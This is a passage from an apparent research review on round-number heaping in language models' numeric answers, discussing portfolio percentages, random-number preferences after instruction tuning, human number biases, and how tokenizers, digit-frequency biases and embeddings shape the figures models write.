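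A prompt can also supply the repeated figure. In another part of their experiment, Wadi and Fredette told the models that their social security number ended in 15 or 95, asked whether they would buy the product for that many dollars, and then asked for the maximum they would pay. The models' average answer was about $78 with the higher number and about $31 with the lower one, compared with $46 when the prompt contained no such number. For one version of Llama 4, the correlation between the number and the answer was 1.000 on five of the six products. Because there were only two numbers, a correlation that high means nearly all the answers in each group were the same. If that model had repeated the 15 or the 95, every answer would have been a multiple of 5 without any rounding.

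### Rounding in portfolio shares

Ross and Lo measured how often OpenAI models used round percentages when dividing clients' savings among investment products. The prompt did not ask for round percentages, but without web search, between 89% and 100% of the figures were multiples of 5, depending on the model. The models scored 0.87 to 1.00 on the index of excess rounding, which reaches 1 when every figure is a multiple of 5.

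Ross and Lo then required each model to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions before it gave advice.

| Model | Multiples of 5 without search | Multiples of 5 with search | Index without search | Index with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 96% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.4 family (three models) | 89–97% | 63–69% | 0.87–0.96 | 0.54–0.61 |

They conclude that the preference for round numbers is deeply ingrained, because it persisted through the search. That conclusion fits GPT-4o, but a drop this large in the GPT-5.4 models suggests that their rounding depends heavily on what else is in the conversation.

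Wider spreading of the money does not seem to explain why the models rounded less with search results, although a portfolio with many small holdings has more use for percentages such as 3% or 7%. GPT-4o had the largest change in how widely it spread the money, but its rounding changed less than any other model's. The largest GPT-5.4 model spread its money only slightly more widely and rounded much less.

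The models more likely picked up precision from the exact figures they found, much as people in the human experiment gave more exact amounts after seeing more exact cues. The written justifications give this explanation some support. Two other AI models compared justifications written with and without search and judged which referred more to current rates and economic conditions. They chose the search version in every case for the largest GPT-5.4 model and in 96% of cases for the middle one, but in only 10% for GPT-4o. The smallest GPT-5.4 model fits the explanation less well, since its figure was 45% but its rounding fell by about as much as the others'. A cleaner test would give all the models the same search results, with the rates written as 4.37% for half the clients and as "about 4%" for the rest.

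These figures are percentages, not valuations. A request to divide 100% among products already suggests simple fractions, and an adviser who recommends 60% in shares isn't rounding a more exact number. A round percentage can also produce a dollar amount that doesn't look round. Fifteen per cent of $8,192,000, the largest savings in the experiment, is $1,228,800. So the study shows that the models tend to use multiples of 5 when they divide a whole, but their dollar valuations could follow a different pattern.

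### When rounding is a merit

Heaping seems to be an error when a researcher is measuring the model's own values. When a model stands in for people, heaping is a merit only if the heaps are in the right places and about the right size. With the concert amounts, for example, a model could put a heap in the right place but make it too large. If 10,000 won is the most a third of people would pay and the model gives that answer for everyone, the organiser could not tell how many people would pay more, or how many would not come at that price.

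The models could also round in the right places by coincidence. *LLM-SAA* credits them with "world knowledge about round-number reporting", meaning that they have learned how people answer such questions. But GPT-4o also gave only multiples of 5 when it divided savings without web search, a task in which it was not imitating anyone. A model with that tendency would produce drops at 64 and 69 pesos without having learned how Filipino shoppers bid. The company setting a price earns the same profit either way, but the difference matters if it wants to use the model for another product or question, because the tendency helps only where people share it.

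Dovern and Glas's inflation survey of German households would make a good test of whether a model has learned how people answer. Nearly all the households used multiples of 5 when they assigned probabilities, but few did when they gave a single forecast, and a model that had learned this pattern would show the same difference. Most inflation rates are so small that even a model that rounds heavily might not forecast a multiple of 5, so the test would also need to check for whole and half percentages.

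A model can be useful for predicting how a group will behave but not how its individual members will. In the auction study, GPT-4o's answers differed by an average of 22.4 pesos from the bids of the people it was supposed to imitate. Pairing its answers with people at random gave an average difference of 23.1 pesos, so the descriptions of individual customers hardly helped to predict their bids. The heaps in such answers could help to set a single price for everybody, but they would be a poor basis for personal discounts.

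The second half of the claim, that rounding is an error when studying the model's own values, is too strong. A round answer can be exactly right, and if the model's value is vague, it may be the most honest answer, since writing $97.40 instead of $100 would only add false precision. Rounding becomes an error when a researcher treats the rounded figure as exact, or when the model would have written the same figure for almost anything.

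In some uses, the rounded figure is itself the decision. A client who follows GPT-4o's advice puts 15% into bonds, and there may be no more exact percentage behind the recommendation. Wadi and Fredette are concerned with AI agents that shop on people's behalf. If such an agent sets a maximum of $50 and refuses anything more expensive, its willingness to pay in practice is $50, even if it chose that figure out of habit. Someone predicting the agent's purchases should therefore keep the rounding, but would want to correct for it when testing whether the agent values a docking station more than a weighted vest.

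Studies don't always make clear whether a model's dollar figure is a limit of its own, a guess at what a typical shopper would pay, or an estimate of the shop price. Wadi and Fredette's basic prompt told the models only to answer the questions, and then asked, "What is your dollar maximum willingness-to-pay for this product?" A model could answer that in any of the three ways. Wadi and Fredette judged the answers by how far they were from the list price, which suits price estimates better than willingness to pay, because a shopper who would pay only $20 for $57 worth of coffee pods hasn't made a mistake. Asking each model for all three figures separately would show whether the answers heap at the same figures each time. If they did, that would suggest a habit in writing numbers, although a product whose price and value were both close to $50 could produce the same result.

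An experiment in *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) could help test the stand-in half of the claim. 530 people from 52 countries talked to four AI models and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. GPT-4o then role-played each person with the same materials. Where both gave amounts, a researcher could count how often real and simulated users chose each figure, and check whether the heaps fall on the same figures and are the same size. The simulated heaps may well be too large, because the simulated users were far more alike than the real ones.

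GPT-4o dates from 2024, however, and newer models may round differently. None of these studies includes open-ended dollar answers from a frontier model released in 2026. The closest evidence is the GPT-5.4 portfolios, where the amount of rounding changed substantially when the models had to search the web first.

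## Requests for a random number, where tuned models avoid round figures

Ansari asked 18 small open models for a random integer between 1 and an upper limit of 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. The instruction-tuned versions almost never gave a multiple of 10. The request has nothing to do with value, and every number in the range is an equally good answer, so a model that writes round figures whatever the question should have given them here too.

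### Computing the distribution

Earlier studies sent the same request many times and counted the answers. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) tested six models in seven languages, over three ranges and at six temperatures, with 100 calls for each combination. A hundred calls are enough to find a model's most common answer, but they reveal little about the numbers it avoids. A number with a true probability of 1% would be missing from 100 answers 37% of the time.

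Ansari avoided this problem by calculating the probabilities directly, which is possible with open models because anyone can read their scores for each token. Ansari started with the formula from the first section, which multiplies the token probabilities of an answer by the probability of stopping there and so distinguishes 1 from 17. Many models treat a number with a space in front of it as a different token, so Ansari added the probabilities of both spellings, then divided by the total for all numbers in the range. For example, if the two spellings of 17 have probabilities of 0.285 and 0.015, and the model gives a valid number 80% of the time, the final probability of 17 is 0.30 / 0.80, or 0.375.

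That division can mislead when a model rarely gives a valid number. The base version of Mistral-7B would have had the most even distribution in the study, but that distribution described only 2.7% of its output. Ansari therefore excluded cases where the chance of a valid answer was below 10%. That left 15 models with usable results for both base and tuned versions.

Ansari also checked the method by sampling 5,000 answers from one tuned model. The most likely answer was 15 by both methods, with 58.7% of the valid answers in the sample and a calculated probability of 57.9%. The check covered only one model and one prompt format, so it could have missed an error specific to another model's tokens.

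### What tuning changes

Ansari measured how uneven a distribution is by adding up the absolute differences between each number's probability and an equal share, then halving the total. The result is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. A model that always gives the same number between 1 and 30 scores 29/30, or about 0.967, the highest possible score for that range.

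All 15 models became less even after tuning, though by very different amounts. These are six of them, for the range 1 to 30:

| Model | Distance from even, base | Distance from even, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
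| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

Before tuning, Gemma-3-4b gave 17 slightly less than an equal share. Afterwards it gave 17 with a probability of 0.9996.

The prompts could account for some of this difference, because the tuned models received a plain request, while the base models first saw two worked examples, with the answers 4 and 9. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports an experiment that kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model. The experimenters took the changes that tuning makes to a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its output, and added them to a base model in different proportions. They then asked the model to choose among two to five options with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. For a Qwen2.5 model, the average distance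 from the requested probabilities was 0.198 with none of the changes, 0.459 with all of them, and 0.519 when they were made a quarter larger. Extensive further training on data other than instructions, much of it code, did not have this effect, and the resulting model did slightly better than the base model.

The software that selects the tokens contributes little to the unevenness. Many systems discard the least likely tokens and choose only among those in the top 95% of the probability. For the range 1 to 30, Ansari found that this rule raised the distance from an even distribution by a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082, while tuning raised it by between 0.115 and 0.831.

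### Multiples of 5 and 10

Ansari compared the probability each group of numbers received with what it would receive if the distribution were even. In the table below, 1.00 means an equal share. The figures are medians across models, and the two groups of round numbers leave out the endpoints of each range.

| Group | Version | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | Base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
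| | Tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Other multiples of 5 | Base | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| | Tuned | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Endpoints | Base | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| | Tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last column is the most informative, because the shorter ranges contain few round numbers. Between 1 and 20, the only multiple of 10 that is not an endpoint is 10. Between 1 and 100 there are nine, from 10 to 90, and they would get 9% of an even distribution. The median base model gave them about 8%, and the median tuned model less than 0.05%.

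A tuned model with these median shares would score about −0.23 on the index of excess rounding used for the portfolios, close to the minimum of −0.25. GPT-4o's portfolio percentages scored at least 0.95.

Some of the drop would occur even if tuned models did not avoid round numbers, because a model that nearly always answers 42 leaves almost no probability for any other group. Suppose a model gives one favourite non-round number 85% of the time and spreads the remaining 15% evenly over the other 99 numbers. Its distance from even would be about 0.84, the median for tuned models on this range, and every group without the favourite would have about 0.15 of its equal share. The multiples of 10 have much less than that, which suggests that the models avoid them in particular. The other multiples of 5 have 0.16, so concentration on a favourite could explain their low figure by itself.

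This estimate is rough, because a model doesn't spread the remaining probability evenly. A better check would remove each model's most probable number and recalculate the shares. Ansari did this when comparing odd and even numbers, and found a clear bias toward odd numbers in tuned models only for the range 1 to 100. The same check would be easy for round numbers, since the calculated distributions are public.

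### Favourite numbers

The most frequent answer was mostly the same across the tuned models when the range was short, but not when it was long. Ansari tested most of these models with two prompt formats, which gave 33 usable cases for each range, compared with 16 for base models.

| Range | Most common favourite, tuned | Cases | Most common favourite, base | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 30 of 33 | 3 | 13 of 16 |
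| 1 to 10 | 7 | 28 of 33 | 7 | 11 of 16 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 | 12 of 33 | 15 | 5 of 16 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 | 14 of 33 | 17 | 6 of 16 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 | 13 of 33 | 50 | 4 of 16 |

Tuning does not push all models towards the same number. For the range 1 to 30, it made 17 more likely in ten models and less likely in five. Before tuning, Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 about 18% of the time, more often than any other number. Afterwards it gave 15 over 99% of the time.

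Coronado-Blázquez found the same favourites in the short ranges, 3 or 4 when the range went up to 5 and usually 7 when it went up to 10. When the range went up to 100, the most popular numbers were 37, 47 and 73. Each was also a favourite in some of Ansari's cases, but 42 was more common there. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample* tested five other families of tuned models on the same range, and their favourites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. The last is an endpoint, so not every tuned model avoids endpoints.

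The answer also varies with the language of the request. At the highest temperature, Google's Gemini 2.0 chose 7 from the range 1 to 10 in 100% of calls in English, 57% in French and 34% in Japanese. This variation suggests that the model does not have a fixed preference for the digit 7. Coronado-Blázquez also argues that the frequency of numbers in text does not explain the choices, because the models almost never chose 1, the most common first digit in many kinds of data.

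Larger models do not seem to spread their choices more evenly. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, for a number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. Every 70-billion version was further from an even distribution than its 8-billion counterpart. The base models' most common answer was 7, and tuning made it far more common.

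The tuned models spread their answers more widely when they gave ten numbers in a single reply, partly because they avoided repeats. The most common number of repeats in a reply was zero for the tuned models and three for true random draws. A similar effect may explain why GPT-4o's simulated bids for cocoa products came closer to the overall distribution of human bids when it gave 25 amounts in one reply. If so, the wider spread is not evidence that the model had a better estimate of how much customers differ.

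These favourites suggest that repeated answers may not reflect a definite value. Gemma-3-4b would answer 17 almost every time, although nothing about the request makes 17 better than 16 or 18. A model that answers $50 a hundred times in a row may have no better reason for choosing that amount.

### How people choose a random number

People also favour some numbers, though less strongly. Kubovy and Psotka (1976), in *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, asked 558 passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. Their answers and those from three earlier studies totalled 1,770, of which 28.4% were 7. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o gave 7 in 97% of calls.

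The writer Ian Leslie describes how Kubovy and Psotka investigated why people choose 7. When they changed the range to 6 to 15, only 17% of people chose 7. About 17% also chose it from the original range when the experimenter casually mentioned 7 as an example. When asked for a number in the twenties, 28% chose 27, but only 15% chose 77 when asked for one in the seventies. A general fondness for 7 would not explain these changes. Kubovy and Psotka concluded that people choose a number that looks spontaneous, and so rule out 0 and 9 because they are at the ends, 5 because it is in the middle, and even numbers and multiples of 3 because they belong to familiar groups.

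There is a mathematical version of this idea. Gauvrit and Delahaye (2011), in *A short note on number preference*, describe a model by Griffiths and Tenenbaum in which people choose the number x that would best convince someone else that it was random. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x was random is

P(random | x) = P(x | random) P(random) / [P(x | random) P(random) + P(x | rule) P(rule)]

where "rule" means that the number came from some simple pattern, such as choosing an endpoint. A truly random process gives every number the same chance, so the most convincing number is the one that the rules are least likely to produce. Between 0 and 9 that number is 7, since it has none of the special properties in the model.

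The same reasoning can explain why people might avoid round numbers. Suppose half of all answers from 1 to 100 are random and half come from the rule "name a multiple of 10". A random answer has a 1% chance of being 50, and an answer from the rule has a 10% chance, so someone who hears 50 should put the probability that it was random at 1/11, or about 9%. The rule can't produce 37, so someone who hears 37 can be sure it was random, and a person who wants to seem random does better to say 37 than 50.

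Number preferences also vary by culture. Gauvrit and Delahaye cite studies in which 9 was more popular than 7 in Nigeria and 3 was the favourite in Turkey. They suggest combining the two explanations, since people in different cultures may notice different properties of numbers.

Studies have found that people also avoid round numbers, although Ansari treats this as a feature of tuned models with no counterpart in the human studies cited, and notes that it is not part of Kubovy and Psotka's account. Wang, Potter van Loon and colleagues (2016), in *Number preferences in lotteries*, analysed about five million combinations of numbers from the Dutch Lotto and more than half a million from a casino promotion. In the Lotto, each multiple of 10 appeared in 12.7% of combinations on average, against 13.2% for other even numbers. In the casino game, the figures were 2.48% and 2.68% of picks. The gap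 was larger in the casino game, at about 7% in relative terms compared with 4% in the Lotto. Some Lotto players kept a combination that the computer had suggested at random, which would hide part of their own preferences, while the casino offered no such suggestions.

An informal survey of 200,000 people by the YouTube channel Veritasium also found that people avoid round numbers. According to Upworthy's *Pick a random number between 100. You probably chose 37*, the least popular choice was 90, followed by 30, 40, 70, 80 and 60. The participants were not a representative sample, but this list is unlikely to be due to chance.

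Tuned models may have learned from people to avoid round numbers, and then come to avoid them much more consistently than people do. Ansari could not test this because the developers have not published their tuning data. The written reasoning of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 hints at how the avoidance might work. In about 10% of the cases Coronado-Blázquez examined, the model considered a number near the middle of the range, such as 50, and immediately rejected it. In one published example, it dismissed 10 as too obvious. This is weak evidence about the cause, though, because the model often gave a different number from the one it had settled on while reasoning.

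### From random numbers to dollar amounts

People seek or avoid round numbers depending on the task. Wang and colleagues point out that lottery players avoid round numbers, although people use them more than other numbers in many other contexts. They attribute this to players wanting combinations that look random. Baird and Noma (1975), in *Psychophysical study of numbers*, asked people to produce numbers that they thought others would produce. The answers were mostly multiples of 1, 10 and 100, and less often of 5, 50 and 500. The task involved no valuation, so people can favour round numbers even when they have no uncertain value to report.

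Asking people for a random number can produce different answers from asking for their favourite, even though both choices are arbitrary. In *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, Nelson (2013) asked one group for a random number from 1 to 100 and another for their favourite. Some favourites, including 7 and 42, were clearly more common than the rest, while three numbers tied as the most common random answer. A number's popularity in one group correlated only moderately with its popularity in the other (0.48).

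Without web search, GPT-4o used only multiples of 5 when it divided savings among investment products. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, so at most 22% of its answers were multiples of 5, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Its strong preference for round numbers therefore disappears when the task changes, though this doesn't show that it avoids them. The comparison would be better if the same researchers had given both tasks to the same version of the model.

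The range of possible answers can't be the whole explanation. Dai and Wang asked six models for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and the models gave multiples of 5 at least 89% of the time. Ansari tested different models, but asked them for a random number from almost the same range.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the habit explanation, in which models write round figures whatever the question. A weaker general preference is still possible, because asking for a random number may discourage round answers enough to hide it. The base models' slight excess of 5, 15, 25 and similar numbers could be a trace of that preference. But they gave multiples of 10 only about as often as expected by chance, so any such preference would have to be small or specific to certain numbers.

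A habit could also be specific to questions about money. A model might write 42 whenever someone asks for a random number and $100 whenever someone asks what a good is worth, without either answer reflecting a value it holds. Ansari's results can't distinguish this from a model that has a rough value and rounds it, so they narrow the habit explanation for dollar answers but don't rule it out.

The experiments also differ in setup. Ansari tested only models with 8 billion weights or fewer, in English and with one main wording, and switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode. The prompt set an upper limit of 100 or less, whereas an open-ended valuation question sets no limit and can draw answers of $500 or $1,000. When the limit is 100, a model might avoid 100 because it is an endpoint, even if it would readily give $100 as a price.

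A more direct test would ask one model for a random number from 1 to 100, a random dollar amount from $1 to $100, and the most it would pay for each of several goods in that price range. If the random dollar amounts bunched at $50 while the plain numbers bunched at 42, mentioning money would be enough to produce round figures. If both bunched at 42 and only the valuations were round, the cause would have to be something about judging value. The goods should differ widely in worth, from a sandwich to a winter coat, to distinguish a figure repeated regardless of the item from a rounded estimate of its value.

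## How digits and tokens shape the figure a model writes

A language model writes a dollar amount one token at a time, and models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. Some write 1337 as four tokens, one for each digit. Others use tokens of up to three digits, so 1337 becomes 133 and 7. The split determines which tokens the model chooses between at each step, so it could affect which amounts the model is more likely to write, even if it has a definite value to report.

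### Single digits and groups of three

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and developers finalize it before training starts. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) reports that Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama use one token per digit, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports that Mistral and Gemma 2 also split numbers into digits, but OLMo 2 does not.

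| Split | $100 | $1000 | $1,000 | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1 / , / 0 / 0 / 0 | Qwen, Mistral, Gemma 2, early Llama |
| Up to three digits per token | 100 | 100 / 0 | 1 / , / 000 | gpt-oss, newer Llama, OLMo 2 |

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) mention another approach in *TokSuite*, in which the developer sets no rule for numbers and the tokenizer learns from text which strings get their own token. Tokenizers tend to give common strings a single token and split rarer ones, so a round number such as 5000 could take fewer tokens than 5013.

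With both splits in the table, 1000 begins with 100, so whether the model writes $100 or $1000 depends on whether it stops after 100. Such stopping points are less common with grouped tokens, because the model writes any whole amount below $1,000 as one token and selects $5, $50 or $500 in a single step.

The grouping rule applies only to unbroken runs of digits, so a comma changes how a figure divides into tokens. A model with grouped tokens writes $1,000 as "1", "," and "000", but writes $100 with the single token "100". The two figures therefore differ at the first token, and $1,000 shares its first token with $1 and $1.50 instead. With single-digit tokens, $1,000 and $100 both start with "1" and differ at the second token.

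Suppose a model with grouped tokens gives 100 a probability of 0.30 as the first token and gives 1 a probability of 0.25. After the 100, it stops with probability 0.8 and adds a 0 with probability 0.2. After the 1, it always writes a comma and 000. The probability is 0.24 for $100, 0.06 for $1000 and 0.25 for $1,000. The two spellings of a thousand dollars add up to 0.31, which makes a thousand more likely than a hundred, but a researcher who counted only the spelling without a comma would put it at 0.06.

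Calculating an answer distribution for dollar amounts therefore means adding up all the spellings of each amount, as Ansari did for random numbers with and without a space in front. The counting rule also has to handle commas. Huang and Liu counted a number as complete when its digits were followed by a non-digit, which works for numbers from 1 to 30 but would count $1,000 as $1.

Even one spelling of a number can have several token sequences. A model whose tokens group digits could write 1000 as 10 and 00 instead of 100 and 0. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) shows that models sometimes produce the same text through different tokens. The study is about billing, and it finds that customers who pay by the token can pay up to 15% more for identical German text. The same variation could make a calculated probability slightly too low if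 the calculation counts only one token sequence.

### How greedy decoding can miss the likeliest figure

At temperature zero, a model takes the likeliest token at each step, which does not always lead to the likeliest figure. In this invented answer distribution, $100 is the most likely answer, but more of the probability is on figures that start with 2:

| Figure | Probability |
|---|---|
| $100 | 0.40 |
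| $200 | 0.20 |
| $250 | 0.20 |
| Other figures starting with 2 (say, $225) | 0.05 |
| All other figures (say, $500) | 0.15 |

A model with single-digit tokens chooses the first digit before the rest of the figure. If 2 has a probability of 0.45 and 1 has 0.40, the model writes 2 and can no longer answer $100. It then answers $200 or $250, which are each half as likely as $100. A model with grouped tokens would compare the whole figures and answer $100.

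The gap between the two kinds of model shrinks as the temperature rises. These are the chances of getting $100 from the same distribution:

| Temperature | Single-digit tokens | Grouped tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 60% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |

At temperature 1, splitting a figure into single-digit tokens makes no difference, because the probabilities of the digits multiply to the figure's original probability. At lower temperatures, single-digit tokens favour first digits that many plausible figures share. In this example that makes $100 less likely, but it could just as easily make it more likely, since $10, $15, $120, $150 and $1,000 also start with 1.

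This complicates comparisons between models at temperature zero, which Choi and colleagues used in their study of ticket prices for both Qwen2.5, which splits numbers into digits, and Llama 3.2, which groups them. Some of the difference between the models' answers could come from the decoding, since their answers could differ even if both models had the same probability distribution over prices. Sampling at temperature 1 or calculating the whole distribution avoids the problem.

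### A lean towards small digits

Tokenizers determine the steps, but the model still has to choose a digit at each one, and some digits may have an advantage. Benford's law describes how often each digit comes first in many real-world collections of numbers, such as economic records and population statistics. The share of numbers that start with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

or about 30% for 1, 18% for 2 and less than 5% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar pattern in a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text, and tested whether models reproduce it.

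The study used seven kinds of arithmetic problem, with over 1,000 examples of each, and balanced the correct answers so that every digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often. All six open models tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%. The skew was much stronger in its mistakes, where the first wrong digit followed Benford's law closely. So the skew towards small digits seems to matter most when a model doesn't know the answer.

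Shao and colleagues also looked for the source of the preference for small digits inside the models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The researchers read off a provisional answer after every layer and found that the preference emerged mainly in the last few layers, mostly from neurons in the feed-forward parts. Across the model, the neurons' preferences for the ten digits had a correlation of 0.95 with the digits' frequencies in the training text.

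Shao and colleagues then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured 1, but only while the model was writing digits. On problems about whole-number roots, the share of 1s in Mistral-7B's output fell from 21.6% to 10.7%, so the neurons clearly affect which digit appears. But accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +1.3 percentage points across four models and four tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the neurons corrected 5.0% of the answers about roots, but overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so about 5.8% of the answers must have gone from right to wrong. These results are weak support for the researchers' view that these neurons cause arithmetic errors. They make no causal claim about the training text, and the models they tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

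A model with the same lean in its dollar answers would write $100 more often than $200, and $200 more often than $500. A valuation question might even reveal the lean, since it has no correct answer to calculate. But the lean can't explain round-number heaping by itself. Under Benford's law, 9.7% of numbers start with 4 and 7.9% start with 5, so a model that followed it would write $40 more often than $50, yet heaps form at $50. The lean also doesn't appear in every task. When Coronado-Blázquez asked models for a random number, they almost never chose 1.

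### Roundness in a model's number embeddings

Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested what the embeddings of 0 to 999 reveal about divisibility. They trained a simple classifier, known as a linear probe, to predict the remainder of a number after division by 2, 3, 4 and so on, using only its embedding. Their main test model had about 300 million parameters, used grouped tokens and had learned from 10 billion tokens of web text. Converted from their chance-corrected scores to ordinary accuracy, the results were:

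| Divisor | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 20% |
| 10 | 87% | 10% |
| 3, 7 and 9 | Near chance | 33%, 14% and 11% |

Existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters had nearly perfect scores for 2, 5 and 10. Their embeddings therefore contain the information a model would need to distinguish a round number like 250 from 253. But the same probe also has to recognise numbers that end in 7, so the result shows only that the last digit is available, not that models represent roundness as a special property.

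Which remainders are readable depends on the base of the numeral system. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, the readable remainders were those after division by 3, 5 and 15.

How often each number occurs in ordinary text also follows patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as it would if people wrote 20, 25 and 30 more often than the numbers in between. Fu and colleagues trained another model on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same. Its embeddings still had the repeating patterns, but the probe could no longer predict remainders. A model can thus learn how often round numbers occur without learning anything about how people use them.

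A model may write $100 partly out of habit, because 100 is common in its training text. Dutulescu and colleagues describe a related weakness of using a single token for a whole number. The model has to learn 153 and 154 as separate symbols, and many numbers occur too rarely for it to learn how they differ in size. A model that has seen 150 often and 153 rarely might write 150 instead, although Dutulescu and colleagues did not test this.

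However, embeddings and tokenizers can't fully explain rounding, because they stay the same while a model's rounding changes with the task. GPT-4o, for example, rounded differently when dividing savings than when giving random numbers.

### What a model settles before the first digit

When each digit is its own token, $100 and $150 don't differ until the second digit. A model might select that digit only when it gets there, or it might already favor one of the two amounts before it writes the 1.

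Huang and Liu tested this by asking Qwen3-4B for a whole number from 1 to 30. For one prompt, the model answered 17, but when they raised the activity of a single neuron just before the answer, it answered 15. They removed the edit before the model processed the 1 that both answers share, so the edit could change the second digit only through the intermediate results that the model had stored for earlier tokens. Swapping the affected results between the edited and unedited runs also swapped the answers.

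The probabilities of the two answers were already fairly close on this prompt. The edit lowered the probability of 17 from 60% to 49% and raised that of 15 from 40% to 51%. Huang and Liu picked the prompt because it was the only one of eighteen for which an edit had changed the most likely answer. On a new prompt, where 17 was much more likely, a slightly stronger edit shifted the probabilities but the answer stayed at 17.

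The influence on later digits extended beyond that one prompt. Huang and Liu calculated that, across all eighteen prompts, perfect knowledge of the changes in the first digit would predict only 41% of the movement in the distribution. Most of the remaining movement was between numbers with the same first digit, such as 15 and 17.

The same neuron had a much larger effect on requests for a number from 1 to 40. When Huang and Liu switched it off, the share of answers that were 17 rose from 2% to 77%, averaged over sixteen new wordings. A model's favourite number can thus depend heavily on one small part of the network, at least when all the possible answers are equally good. Huang and Liu do not claim to explain why the model came to prefer 17.

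How much of a number a model has to work out before writing it may depend on its tokens. Standard training corrects a model one token at a time, so a model that writes 578 as a single token has to get all three digits right at once. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models to add three-digit numbers and varied the tokens for reading the problem separately from those for writing the sum. Models that wrote the sum one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, while those that wrote it as one token struggled. How a model read the problem made little difference. The gap was less clear among the best-trained versions, which scored 100% and 98.6% when writing single digits and 98.9% and 85.3% when writing the whole sum as one token.

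The models differed more clearly in their internal state. Baeumel and colleagues tried to read the sum from that state just before each model began to write. They could read all three digits in the models that wrote the whole sum as one token, but only the first in those that wrote single digits.

That experiment had the models write sums backwards, starting with the units, so that no digit depended on a later one. In the normal order, the hundreds digit can depend on a carry from the tens, so the models had to look ahead. The probe could identify the second digit 29% or 69% of the time in that order, depending on how the model read the problem, compared with 11% or 12% when the models wrote backwards. The models prepared later digits only when the first digit depended on them.

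A dollar valuation has no carries, so a model with single-digit tokens may write a 1 before it has settled whether to stop at $10, $100 or $1000. A model with grouped tokens has to choose between $10 and $100 immediately. If the results for addition apply to valuations, then when someone repeats the question, models with single-digit tokens should give answers that differ by a factor of ten more often than models with grouped tokens do. This prediction comes from small models trained only on addition. Huang and Liu's results suggest one reason it could fail, which is that a larger model's state before the first digit influences the second digit.

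A tenfold difference is unlikely to come from simply miscounting zeros. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measured errors in a number's length and in its digits separately. When GPT-4o added very long integers, it usually got the length right but individual digits wrong. When models had to give the larger of two very long decimals, the length of their answers was often very wrong. But GPT-4o was almost perfect at adding short integers, and most dollar valuations have only two to four digits.

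### How to test tokenizers on dollar values

All these experiments used arithmetic, random numbers or embeddings. A search for a study that varied the tokenizer and measured dollar valuations found none.

Comparing existing models gives only a hint of how the tokenizer affects the numbers they write. Qwen3-4B and OLMo-2-7B split numbers differently, yet the tuned versions of both favoured 17 when Ansari asked for a number from 1 to 30, so something other than the split probably makes 17 popular. Such comparisons are hard to interpret for valuations because the models also differ in training text, size and tuning. Researchers often overlook the tokenizer. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models with different splits without saying so. They could not tell whether another six did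 the same, because the developers had not released or described the tokenizers.

TokSuite could provide a much fairer comparison. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen base models of about one billion parameters each, with the same architecture, starting values and mix of training text, but a different tokenizer for each. The Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 tokenizers split numbers into single digits, as does ByT5, which works with individual bytes. The Llama 3.2 tokenizer groups digits together.

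Because these are base models, a researcher would give each one the beginning of a sentence, such as "To avoid a three-hour delay, most travellers would pay up to $". The researcher would then calculate the probability of every whole-dollar amount up to perhaps $2,000, treating "1,000" and "1000" as the same amount. Each round figure's probability could then be compared with those of its neighbours, and the test repeated for goods of very different value.

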